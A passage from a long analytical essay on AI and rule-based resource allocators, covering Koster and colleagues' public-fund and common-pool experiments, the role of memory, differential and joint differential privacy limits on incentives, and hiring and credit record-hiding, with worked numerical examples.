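4. They adjusted the allocator's weights 10,000 times to raise its expected vote against a strong rival. Each adjustment used 512 simulated games under the allocator, or about five million games in all.
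5. They tested the result on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The allocator was tested against three hand-made rules: the equal split, the proportional split, and one that divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment that people give. Under the third rule, a player who gives 1 coin out of 2 receives as much as one who gives 5 out of 10. This helps poorer players but can discourage a rich one. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, if everyone gives everything, the rich player puts in 10 coins and gets back 6.4.

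Each group played ten rounds under the AI allocator and ten under a rival, in varying order. The players then voted on which should run a final paid game.

| Rival | Vote for the AI allocator |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Proportional split | 60.8% |
| Split by fraction of endowment given | 54.5% |

The AI allocator won 64.5 percent of the vote against the third rule when endowments were equal. In the two most unequal conditions it won 47.4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

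The allocator's policy resembled the third rule but was harsher on free riders. Players who gave less than about half of their endowment got almost nothing back. The allocator could impose this penalty in the same round, so it didn't need a record of past behaviour.

### Human referees who could remember

Koster and colleagues also compared the allocator with human referees. They recruited 61 former players for this role, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees could use everything they had seen in earlier rounds. Another 244 people each played one game under a human referee and one under the AI, without knowing which was which. The four players in each game had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4.

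The AI won 63.3 percent of the vote in the preprint by Koster and colleagues and 62.4 percent in the journal version. The researchers delayed the AI's decisions to imitate human response times, and it took an average of 40 seconds per round while the referees took 33, so speed does not explain the win.

The referees responded less to contributions than the AI did. They were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they under-rewarded poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had.

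This shows that an allocator without memory can beat people who have it, but it doesn't show that memory was useless, because the AI and the referees differed in many other ways. The AI had trained on millions of simulated games, whereas each referee had practised on three full games and a short refresher. The published analyses also describe how referees responded to contributions, but not whether they used earlier rounds at all. A referee who ignored the history would have gained nothing from being able to see it. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers would have needed a second AI allocator that differed only in having memory, and they did not train one for this game.

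### Why the researchers withheld memory

Koster and colleagues wanted a policy that people could inspect. They could summarise a policy without memory in a chart whose axes were the rich player's contribution and the other players' average contribution.

The researchers add that players found the allocator more transparent and predictable than another AI allocator trained on simulated players who pursued only their own payoff. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of memory, because the other allocator, described as otherwise identical, presumably had no memory either. Players also rated the first allocator as more transparent than the equal split, one of the simplest possible rules, so the ratings may partly reflect how much people liked the results.

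Privacy was another reason, but the protection limits only the allocator's memory. The researchers logged the contributions in their own system and later released the data without names.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues also argue that the allocator applies "a general standard to everyone" because payouts do not depend on identity or history. This argument is the weakest of the three, and the journal version omits it. A rule that suspends anyone with three violations also applies one standard to everyone, even though it uses their history. Removing memory has the narrower effect that two people who do the same thing today get the same treatment today. Whether that is fairer depends on whether past behaviour should count.

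The researchers expected these benefits to come with a drawback. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same people, describes withholding memory as deliberately limiting the allocator's power. Nobody has measured how much power the allocator lost in the public fund game.

### A pool that players have to refill

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the common-pool study. The allocator makes its offers first, returned units grow by 40 percent, and the pool cannot exceed its initial 200 units.

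If the allocator always hands out the whole pool, the pool stays full when players return 1/1.4, or about 71 percent, of what they receive. Together they then keep about 57 units per round, or 2,286 over 40 rounds. If they return only half, the pool shrinks by 30 percent every round, and they keep just 333 units in total before it runs out. But any one player can keep more this round by returning less.

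The researchers tested three hand-made rules, all given by one formula:

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

R is the current pool, cᵢ is the amount player i returned last round, and C is the total all four players returned that round. The weight w is the share of the pool that the allocator divides equally. The equal rule has w = 1, so it doesn't use past behaviour. The mixed rule (w = 0.5) and the proportional rule (w = 0) do.

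Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing in one round gets no offer in the next. The player then has nothing to return, and so gets no offers for the rest of the game.

The AI allocator received the size of the pool and each player's latest offer and return, and its recurrent memory unit could retain information from the start of the game. The researchers again trained it on virtual players, this time to maximise the total units that players kept. They then tested each rule on 40 groups of four people over 40 rounds.

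| Rule | Past conduct it can use | Inequality (Gini) | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | last round | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | last round | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| AI allocator | whole game | just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

The last figure, 55 percent, probably means 22 of all 40 games, though the paper's wording is slightly unclear. If it meant 55 percent of the games that lasted, it would be a share of 26 games (65 percent of 40), and no whole number of games is 55 percent of 26.

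Players kept about 150 percent more under the AI allocator than under the proportional rule, the best of the three hand-made rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules, but most of those pools collapsed and left everybody with little.

The AI's pools lasted hardly more often than those under the proportional rule, so survival alone can't explain the much larger surplus. Waste may be part of the explanation. In simulations by Koster and colleagues, the last remaining player tended to return more than the pool needed, and anything above 200 units was lost. With all four players active, returns under the AI allocator stayed close to the sustainable level.

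### Short exclusions and generous readmission

The AI allocator often cut off players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues compare this to strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that punish readily and forgive quickly. The AI also made more equal offers when the pool was full and became harsher when the pool was low.

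The size of the readmission offer matters because players could return only whole units. Someone offered less than one unit had to keep it, so, like someone offered nothing, they could not show that they would now cooperate.

The researchers also examined whether generous offers or generous returns came first. Under the proportional rule, the previous return determines the offer. Under the AI allocator, offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, and the researchers conclude that the AI coaxed players into returning more. That may be right, but some of the relationship is automatic, because a player offered only 5 units cannot return 40.

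The exclusions also did not always look like punishment. Koster and colleagues note in the preprint's supplement that the AI sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. This may have increased the total, but it would be hard to justify to the person excluded, and the network does not produce reasons for its decisions. A worker who lost a week's shifts after a good week, for example, would want a reason.

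### A simpler rule with a one-round record

The researchers then tried to capture the AI's behaviour in a rule they could explain to players. Their interpolating rule uses the same formula as before, but the weight on equal shares depends on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

The researchers chose the exponent by trying many values on virtual players. Because the exponent is so high, the rule stays almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the offers when one player returned nothing in the previous round and the other three returned equal amounts.

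| Pool (R) | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0.000006 | 33.3 |
| 169 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 198 | 0.80 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

At R = 100, the weight is 0.5²², so the free rider gets almost nothing. At R = 198, the weight is 0.99²², or 0.80, and an equal share is 49.5 units, so the free rider gets about 40. When R is below roughly 169 units, the free rider is offered less than one unit and is effectively excluded from the game.

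Suppose Ana keeps her first 50 units while the other three players return 80 percent of theirs. The pool falls to 168, and Ana's next offer is 0.9 units. The others keep returning 80 percent, the pool recovers to 187, and Ana gets about 11 units, so she has missed one round.

The rule keeps no record of how long Ana has been out or how many offences she has committed. It brings her back because the pool has recovered, which depends on the other players. If they had returned only the sustainable 71 percent, the pool would have settled at about 150 and she would never have got back in.

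This kind of forgiveness also weakens deterrence. If Ana keeps everything she receives and the others go on returning 80 percent, she collects about 99 units in the first four rounds, while each of them keeps about 44. The rule works only if people don't exploit it this patiently, or if the others respond by returning less, so that the pool stays low and Ana stays excluded.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups of people per rule, Koster and colleagues found that the interpolating rule and the AI allocator both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. The interpolating rule produced less inequality than the other two. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, a retrained AI allocator produced more surplus than the interpolating rule, but again more inequality.

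A final experiment tested whether the AI's advantage would disappear as people got to know it. Groups played three games in a row. From the first game to the third, the surplus grew under the AI and shrank under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told players under that rule exactly how much they could keep without draining the pool.

Players rated the interpolating rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the AI, and were more willing to play under it again. However, each group rated only the allocator it had just used, whereas players in the public fund game had tried both options and then voted between them. The researchers had also explained the interpolating rule in plain words, but told the AI's players only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. An explanation of the AI's policy might have narrowed the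 gap in ratings, though it may not have been possible to write one.

### Removing the long memory

The allocator without the recurrent memory unit went through the same training with the same virtual players, then played 40 games with people in the first experiment. Koster and colleagues write in the preprint's supplement that it performed similarly to the original but was "slightly less effective", and they repeat the remark in the journal version. They left the figures out of both versions of the paper to save space.

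The evidence for this important comparison is a single sentence, in which "slightly" might mean 2 percent or 15 percent. With 40 games per version, even the full figures might not show whether the versions really differ. If both had a true survival rate of 65 percent, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

The version without the memory unit still saw the previous round, so the experiment compares a short record with a long one and does not test an allocator with no memory at all.

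An allocator with a record of only one round can distinguish free riders from people who were excluded, provided the record includes its offers. Suppose Ana received 50 units last round and returned none, while Ben received nothing and so had nothing to return. The allocator can tell that Ana free rode and Ben was excluded, so it can cut Ana off and readmit Ben. It can also use the size of the pool to judge when to readmit people, as the interpolating rule does.

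An allocator that sees only last round's figures would have more trouble telling a first offence from a fifth. If Ben has kept everything after each readmission, an allocator with a long memory could exclude him for longer every time. The one without it could not, unless it learned to mark him with unusual offers. The small reported loss suggests such distinctions mattered little in this game, at least for the policies that training found.

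Published results for the interpolating rule support the same conclusion. The rule uses only one round of past behaviour, yet it matched the long-memory AI on surplus in the second experiment. The retrained AI's later win doesn't show that a long memory helps, because a neural network can also respond to the latest round in more complicated ways than a one-line formula can.

A short record is not enough by itself, though. The mixed and proportional rules used the same record as the interpolating rule, but the pool usually collapsed under the mixed rule, and the proportional rule never kept all four players in the game. How an allocator used last round's behaviour mattered more than whether it also had data from earlier rounds.

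A long memory might matter more in other settings. In this game, the allocator saw every return in every round without error. The deterrence condition implies that worse detection requires a longer memory, so a platform that notices one missed delivery in ten cannot assume that last week's record is enough.

### What a full ban would cost in this game

The equal rule better shows what happens without any record. An anonymous allocator with no personal records cannot tell the four players apart, so it has to make them equal offers unless it draws lots.

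Players kept about 150 percent more under the AI allocator than under the proportional rule, and they kept less under the equal rule than under the proportional one. They therefore kept less than 40 percent as much under the equal rule as under the AI allocator. This loss of more than 60 percent is a rough estimate of how much banning personal records would reduce performance in this game.

The equal rule hands out the whole pool every round. Another rule without records could hold some units back, but this would raise the total players keep only if it persuaded them to return a larger fraction of what they receive. If they return the same fraction, holding units back only delays the payouts. At a return rate of one half, players still keep 333 units in the end, however slowly the allocator releases them. In their early data, the researchers varied how much the rules held back and found that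 the best-performing rules always handed out everything.

The available evidence suggests that removing the last round of conduct causes a large loss, while removing all earlier rounds causes a small one. Checking this properly would require training the same network with access to zero, one, five and all previous rounds, and publishing the results for each.

### Why the two games cannot be compared

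Comparing the two AI allocators doesn't show whether memory is worth having, because the studies also differed in many other ways. The first allocator won votes without memory, while the second used memory and sustained a common resource.

The allocator could reward people immediately only in the public fund game. Players in that game also received new coins every round, whereas in the common-pool game a bad round could ruin all the later ones.

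The researchers also trained the allocators for different purposes. A vote share of 62.4 percent cannot be converted into units of surplus, and an allocator trained to maximise surplus might lose an election. The interpolating rule received better ratings in the third experiment, which suggests that players did not simply prefer whichever allocator earned them the most.

Memory allows the method to handle a wider range of games, and Koster and colleagues describe it as a key technical advance over the earlier study. But their test of a version without the memory unit suggests that memory contributed little to the results in this game.

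### Other trained allocators

More recent research has not yet filled this gap. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated players contribute to overlapping local pools, and a trained allocator divides each pool among its members. Cooperation fell to almost nothing under equal sharing, settled at about 50 percent under proportional sharing, and rose to nearly 100 percent under the trained allocator, where the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. The researchers then reduced the allocator's policy to two simpler rules, one based on the resources available and the other on how many neighbours a player has.

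This resembles the interpolating rule, which also adjusts its generosity to circumstances. Two research groups arrived at similar designs, which is mildly encouraging. But the second study compares sharing rules rather than lengths of memory, and its simulated players followed a fixed rule for changing strategy.

Other experiments vary the participants' memory. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), language-model agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Even a short memory sharply reduced cooperation, and with longer memories the agents scattered and mostly defected. Their written reasoning showed that the model interpreted longer memories more negatively. An allocator built on such a model might interpret a long record more negatively than a short one, even if the person's conduct had been the same throughout.

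*DPBench* (2026) found no clear effect of memory on five agents competing for shared resources. The agents reached deadlock in 90 percent of runs without memory, 85 percent with a memory of three steps and 90 percent with a memory of five. Each memory setting had only 20 runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Simulations with the AI Economist, a system trained to set tax rates in a simulated economy, suggest another drawback of looking only at the present. Players gathered materials, built houses and paid tax once a year on that year's income. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the players learned to reduce their tax by moving income from one year to another. Taxing income over several years would make this less profitable, but would require a record of each player's earnings.

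## Differential privacy and the incentives it allows

Memorylessness stops an allocator from using past conduct at all. Differential privacy seems less restrictive, because it lets the allocator use everyone's records as long as no one person's data has much effect on the output. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits that effect, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

### The definition

Let D be all the data the allocator holds, and let D′ be the same data with one person's entries changed. An allocator is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

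P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D′)

Here e is about 2.718, and the output is everything the allocator hands out or announces. At ε = 0, one person's data has no effect. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if Ana's present record gives her a 10 percent chance of suspension, any other record would give her between about 9 and 11 percent. At ε = 1, the range is from 3.7 to 27.2 percent. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) also defines a looser version, which adds a small constant, γ, to the right-hand side.

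A differentially private allocator has to use chance unless it ignores the data. Under the rule that suspends anyone with three violations, a person with two has no chance of suspension and a person with three is certain to be suspended, and no finite ε allows that difference. The pooled rule, which held back one slot for every shift that anyone missed, was unlinkable but not differentially private, because one more missed shift always changes the number of slots. The usual fix is to add random noise to the total. If one person can change a count by at most 1, noise with an average size of 1/ε makes the count differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the noisy count is off by 10 on average.

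### One act or a whole history

The protection depends on what "one person's entries" covers. If D and D′ may differ in a single missed shift, the ε guarantee covers only that shift. For someone who missed 20 shifts, the guarantee for all 20 together is 20ε, which at ε = 0.1 allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to about 7.4. If D and D′ may differ in everything Ana ever did, the ε guarantee covers her whole history, but the noise has to be large enough to hide all of it.

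The guarantee also weakens each time the allocator uses the same records again. Two outputs that are each ε-private are together 2ε-private, and so on. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Pai, Roth and Ullman, quotes a sharper result for long sequences. If a small extra γ is acceptable, k outputs have a total of at most

√(2k ln(1/γ)) ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

Both limits are valid, so a designer can use whichever is smaller. The table takes γ to be one in a million.

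| Weekly decisions, each with ε = 0.1 | Total ε by addition | Total ε by the sharper result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 520 | 52 | 17.5 |

After a year, the guarantee allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 70, so it offers little privacy. To keep the total ε for the year at 1, the platform would need a weekly ε of about 0.025.

Forgetting limits the total for a single act. If a missed shift affects only the next two weekly decisions, its total stops at 0.2. But the total for Ana's whole history keeps rising, because new shifts keep entering it.

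### The largest incentive a private allocator can give

Suppose a platform wants to pay people for good conduct, and the full list of payments has to be ε-private. Let p be the probability that Ana gets a bonus if she behaves well, and q the probability if she behaves badly. Privacy requires p ≤ e^ε q. It applies equally to missing out on the bonus, so 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The gap between p and q is largest when both of these hold with equality, which happens at p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and q = 1/(e^ε + 1). Therefore

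p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The same limit works for rewards of any size between 0 and B. A person's expected reward equals the probability of receiving more than t, added up over every t from 0 to B. Privacy caps the change in that probability at each t, so conduct can shift the expected reward by at most

B(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

With B = 50, this gives:

| ε | Largest possible p − q | Largest possible incentive |
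|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.41 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 49 |

If Ana gives up 10 by behaving well, ε has to be at least about 0.41 for a top reward of 50 to make up for it. Even then the scheme is unattractive, because the allocator has to give the full 50 with 60 percent probability to people who behave well and with 40 percent probability to people who don't. At ε = 0.1, the top reward would have to be about 200 to make up for the same loss.

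Delaying the reward doesn't avoid the limit, because B can be the present value of everything the allocator might later give or withhold. In the earlier deterrence example, a permanent penalty of 6 per period was worth at most 54 today. For that penalty to deter an act that brings a gain of 10, the total ε across all later decisions that use the act has to be at least about 0.37.

Protecting a person's whole history is much more restrictive. If ε = 0.41 covers everything Ana ever does and her lifetime rewards can vary by 50 units, the allocator can compensate her for at most 10 units of effort over her lifetime, and even a hundred bad weeks could lower her rewards by no more than 10 units.

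Standard differential privacy also worsens allocation when nobody's conduct is at issue. Hsu and colleagues consider two kinds of good, each in unlimited supply, where every person values only one kind. For example, half the riders might want to work on Friday and half on Saturday, with room for all of them on either day. If requests are private data, an allocator with ε = 0.1 cannot guarantee more than about 52.5 percent of riders the day they want. Tossing a coin for each rider would satisfy 50 percent on average. A memoryless allocator could satisfy everyone by giving people the day they ask for, so the performance loss is about 47.5 percent.

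### Letting a person's share depend on their own data

The trouble is that Ana's own reward counts as part of the output, so it has to hide her conduct even from Ana, who already knows it. Joint differential privacy drops this requirement. It applies the same inequality only to what everyone else receives:

P(others' shares in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(others' shares in S, given D′)

where D and D′ differ in Ana's data, and the condition must hold for each person in turn. Ana's own share can depend on her data as much as the designer likes. The others learn little about her even if they all get together and compare what they received.

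One way to achieve this is to publish a noisy signal and let each person's share depend only on that signal and their own data. Hsu and colleagues call this the billboard model. If Ana's record changes, Ben's data stays the same and the probability of each possible signal barely changes, so Ben's chance of getting any particular share barely changes either.

Suppose a platform publishes a noisy average attendance figure and pays a bonus of 50 to every rider who beats it. Ana can lose the whole 50 by staying at home, but her absence affects Ben, another rider, only through the average. The limit of 10 at ε = 0.41 no longer applies to her bonus, and the platform no longer has to pay 40 percent of the people who didn't turn up.

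Scarce items are harder to handle because giving one to someone leaves fewer for others. Hsu and colleagues use prices to allocate them, though nobody actually pays these prices. Their method works as follows when applied to shifts.

1. Riders tell the software how much they value each kind of shift, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every price starts at zero.
2. The software goes through the riders in a fixed order. For each rider without a shift, it places a simulated bid on the kind with the highest value minus price.
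3. A counter for each kind of shift keeps a noisy running total of bids. Each time the total rises by roughly the number of places, the price goes up one step.
4. A rider holds a place until enough later bids arrive to push that rider out, and then bids again.
5. The software stops when only a small fraction of riders are still bidding. Each rider's last bid determines the shift they get.

Each rider can work out their shift from the published history of the counts and their own valuations. Because the counts are noisy, too many riders might believe they hold a place, so the software keeps some places in reserve.

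Stopping early matters for privacy because each bid uses up some of the guarantee. If the price step is 0.1 and the software can stop with 10 percent of riders still bidding, the algorithm allows up to 800 rounds. To protect a rider's entire list of valuations, it runs each counter at ε/1,600, a much stricter setting than protecting a single bid would require.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the total value comes within αn of the best possible, where n is the number of people and α is a chosen error, provided there are enough identical copies of each good. The number of copies required grows with 1/(α³ε) and only slowly with the number of people. In theory this is a big improvement on the impossible Friday-and-Saturday problem, but the constants are large. For a million people, ten kinds of good, ε = 1, an error of 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of success, their formula requires more than 100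 billion copies of each good, though a million of each would be enough to give everyone their favourite. An algorithm often needs less than its worst-case proof requires, but this theorem doesn't establish that the method would work on a delivery platform.

Hsu and colleagues prove that, at small ε, the supply of each good has to grow at least in proportion to 1/√α as the permitted error α shrinks. Their proof considers two goods with s copies each, one real buyer, and s spies who all want the same good. If the real buyer wants the other good, all the spies can have what they want. If the real buyer wants the same good, somebody has to go without, and it should be a spy because the proof gives spies low valuations. The spies can then work out what the buyer wanted by comparing what they received.

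The same leak occurs with records. If one Friday shift goes to the rider with fewer absences, and Ben has one absence and doesn't get it, he can infer that Ana has at most one absence. With 200 Friday shifts, he would learn much less about her.

Joint differential privacy also assumes that people can keep their own outcomes private. A rider can do this with a bonus, but a freelancer cannot hide a suspension that removes their profile from search results.

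### When other people have to do the punishing

An allocator that knows who did what can reward Ana directly. Without such an allocator, the other members of her community have to respond to her conduct based only on what they see. Pai, Roth and Ullman ask what happens when the signals members see are differentially private.

Their model scales each round's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a player cheats once and the others then carry on with whatever strategies the signals call for. Cheating changes the probabilities of those signals only slightly, by an amount that ε and γ limit. Everything that can happen from the next round onwards is worth at most d/(1 − d) today, where d is the discount factor. So the expected punishment is at most

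η = (d/(1 − d)) × (ε + γ)

In an equilibrium of the repeated game, therefore, nobody gives up more than η in any round, so play in each round is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. The folk theorem's result that patient players can sustain cooperation then hardly applies, because people act almost as if there were no future rounds.

With d = 0.9 and ε + γ = 0.01, η is 0.09. Suppose that contributing to a common project always lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 on the same scale, after counting the player's own share of the benefit. A player who contributes with probability c loses 0.2c on average. This loss can't exceed η, so c can be at most 45 percent. If ε + γ falls to 0.001, the maximum is 4.5 percent.

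When players receive separate signals instead of a public one, the conclusion is slightly weaker. They may coordinate through their signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, but each still gives up at most η by following their own.

The noise can arise without anyone adding it to protect privacy. If n people see only a noisy count of how many took each action, and the noise in each proportion stays the same size as n grows, ε + γ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Pai, Roth and Ullman give the example of firms that see only a fluctuating market price. In a large market, one firm's extra output hardly affects the price, so the firms cannot sustain a cartel. The theorem therefore rules out harmful arrangements that depend on future punishment, such as cartels, as well as helpful ones.

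The result requires the players' patience to stay fixed while the signals become more private. At d = 0.999, ε + γ = 0.01 gives an η of almost 10, and since η's scale only goes up to 1, the theorem excludes nothing. The result also requires that players learn little about any one person from their own payoffs, so it doesn't cover games where Ben can tell from losing money that Ana cheated him.

A designer who wants real privacy also has to keep γ tiny. Publishing the conduct of 50 randomly chosen riders out of 1,000 each week satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and γ = 0.05, although it completely exposes those 50 people. At d = 0.9, these values permit incentives of up to 0.45.

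Joint differential privacy leaves the members of a community with the same problem, because Ana's conduct still has little effect on what they see. It allows strong incentives only when the allocator provides them, so a platform that adopts it takes over policing from its users.

### How much information a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) measure information by channel capacity, which is the most that a signal can reduce uncertainty about what happened to everyone in the group. A single yes or no carries at most one bit. They compare the capacity per person, C/N, with the discount rate, 1 − d. If the capacity per person is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. More precisely, the average gain from cheating that a group can deter is at most a constant times

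√( d/(1 − d) × C/N )

where the constant depends on the range of payoffs and on how much luck affects each person's results.

With 1,000 riders and a discount rate of 0.1, one weekly announcement about whether the whole group did well gives at most 0.001 bits per rider, far below the discount rate. A random check of 50 riders gives up to 0.05 bits per rider, and a yes or no on every rider gives up to 1 bit. The theorem doesn't give the exact point between these values where cooperation starts, but with random checks cooperation is possible once the maximum number of bits per rider exceeds the discount rate by a factor that grows a little faster than the logarithm of the number of riders.

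The square root makes this limit tighter than that of Pai, Roth and Ullman for patient players. If a system reviews someone's conduct every 100 periods, the stakes can be about 100 periods' payoffs. But luck makes the number of good results vary by about 10, so one act changes the chance of passing by only about a tenth. The incentive is then worth about 10 periods' payoffs instead of 100.

The argument depends on luck partly obscuring how people behaved. If everyone's conduct were perfectly visible, the single announcement "somebody cheated" would reveal even a lone cheat and could support cooperation in a group of any size. But in a large group, accidental failures make that announcement nearly useless.

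Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the same limit holds if only a mediator sees the signal and privately recommends an action to each player. Reducing what the allocator itself learns tightens the limit, but hiding records from the public does not.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's most useful result for designers is about penalties that fall on everybody together. Suppose riders have a good week 90 percent of the time if they make an effort and 10 percent of the time if they don't. Making an effort lowers a rider's weekly payoff by a tenth of the gap between the best and worst weekly payoffs. The platform can punish everyone when too many riders have a bad week, or it can check a random 5 percent of riders and punish those whose week was bad. The table applies their reasoning to find the smallest penalty that works, measured in weeks of that full gap.

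| Number of riders | Penalty on everyone | Penalty on individuals caught in random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | more than 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | more than 10^30 | 2.5 |

A collective penalty has to be rare, or the average loss it imposes would exceed what people have to lose. It is rare only if the threshold is far from a normal week's result, but then one rider almost never changes whether the group passes, so the penalty has to be enormous to compensate. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future weeks together are worth about nine weeks today, so riders have enough to lose for the scheme to work with 1,000 people but not with 10,000.

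Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective incentives fail in large groups even when everyone's results are measured perfectly, unless members' patience grows exponentially with the group's size. Individual penalties work with a check on one rider in twenty. Real organisations seem to have learned to monitor individuals. For example, the Quebec maple syrup cartel monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules.

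This is a problem for unlinkable allocators, which can use the past only as a group total. Adding noise to that total protects people's privacy further and takes away little incentive, because the total gave them little to begin with.

### Privacy is different from forgetting

Differential privacy limits what an allocator's outputs reveal, and memorylessness limits what the allocator uses. A rule can satisfy either without the other.

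| Rule | Memoryless | Differentially private |
|---|---|---|
| Give every rider five slots | yes | yes |
| Divide a fund in proportion to this week's contributions | yes | no |
| Set one bonus rate for all riders from a noisy total of last year's missed shifts | no | yes |
| Suspend anyone with three violations | no | no |

Anyone who sees the payouts from the proportional split can work out exactly what each person gave, even though the allocator has no memory. The bonus rate uses a year of records but reveals almost nothing about any one rider.

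When the protected data is each person's whole past, the two constraints are equivalent at ε = 0. Changing one person's past then has no effect, so changing everyone's, one after another, has no effect either, and the allocator is memoryless. When ε is even slightly above zero, the constraints can differ greatly, because the allocator can learn a lot from the group while learning very little from any one person, such as Ana. With 1,000 riders and ε = 0.01, one rider's past can change a probability by up to about 1 percent, while all their pasts together can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000.

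Differential privacy also leaves the underlying records in place. The allocator needs accurate records to compute its noisy totals, and a hacker or a new owner could read them without any noise. A legal duty to delete data addresses that danger, which no choice of ε can. Differential privacy would not satisfy someone who objects to being judged by old conduct, either. Under the joint version, Ana could lose this month's bonus over something she did ten years ago, as long as nobody else could tell.

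### Privacy noise in school funding

The best-measured case involves need rather than conduct. The US government relies partly on estimates of child poverty in each school district to distribute money under Title I, a programme for schools with many poor children. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated the effects of adding differentially private noise to those estimates. Because the estimates already contain errors, the researchers compared the money districts lose from those errors alone with the money districts would lose from the errors and noise together.

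In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) objected that Steed and colleagues had simulated the unknown true numbers by scattering them around the published estimates. When an estimate is unusually high, the true number is more likely to lie below it than above. Cui and colleagues reran the analysis with two methods that adjust for this. In their *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2023), Steed and colleagues called the proposal a valuable improvement.

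| Method, with ε = 0.1 | Lost through data error | Lost with privacy noise as well | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.8% |
| Hudson-Berger adjustment | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.7% |
| Morris-Lysy adjustment | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.8% |

The estimated damage from ordinary errors varies by more than a billion dollars depending on the method used. Privacy noise adds about $50 million under each method. The standard errors for this increase are between $31 million and $44 million, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is clearly smaller than the damage from ordinary errors. Steed and colleagues found that ordinary errors particularly disadvantage marginalised groups, and that changes to the funding policy could reduce the unequal effects of both errors and noise.

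At ε = 0.1, an allocator that rewards individuals for good conduct loses 95 percent of the incentive it could otherwise offer. The school programme loses comparatively little at the same ε because it funds districts. One child's record hardly changes a district's total, so the noise can hide the child without hiding the district's needs. The programme is therefore not evidence that little is lost to privacy when an allocator has to reward individuals.

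The US Census Bureau used differentially private noise after the 2020 census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). A Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), has banned adding noise to the bureau's official statistics since 4 June 2026. North Carolina's state budget office says the bureau must instead make data coarser, or suppress them if nothing else protects privacy (NC OSBM, 2026). The order does not specify which statistics it covers, so its effect on school funding is still unclear.

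The Association of Public Data Users objects in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that the ban will mean less privacy, less usable data or both, and that rural areas will suffer most. It also argues that noise is often more accurate than rounding. Rounding a count to the nearest hundred causes an average error of about 25, while noise at ε = 0.1 causes an average error of 10. Rounding to the nearest ten would be more accurate than either, but it protects people less. No amount of rounding is differentially private, because one person can still change the published count. With rounding to the nearest hundred, for example, adding one child to a district with 1,049 poor children changes its count from 1,000 to 1,100.

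## Evidence from hiring and credit when records are hidden

An allocator that cannot see people's records still has to choose among people, and it may try to guess what the records contain. Governments have put employers and lenders in this position by restricting questions about criminal convictions and removing old defaults and bankruptcies from credit reports. Economists have used these changes to find out who gains and who loses when a record disappears.

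### Judging people by their group

Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of their group because information about the individual is missing or hard to get. It does not require dislike of the group.

Suppose a platform has 100 riders in the north of a city, 80 of them careful, and 100 in the south, 50 of them careful. Careful riders miss 5 percent of their shifts and careless riders miss 25 percent. The platform offers early booking to anyone it expects to miss less than 10 percent of shifts. It can tell who is careful if it has individual records, but without them it knows only where each rider lives, so it expects every northern rider to miss 9 percent of shifts and every southern rider to miss 15 percent.

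| Riders | Number | Early booking with records | Early booking without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, north | 80 | yes | yes |
| Careless, north | 20 | no | yes |
| Careful, south | 50 | yes | no |
| Careless, south | 50 | no | no |

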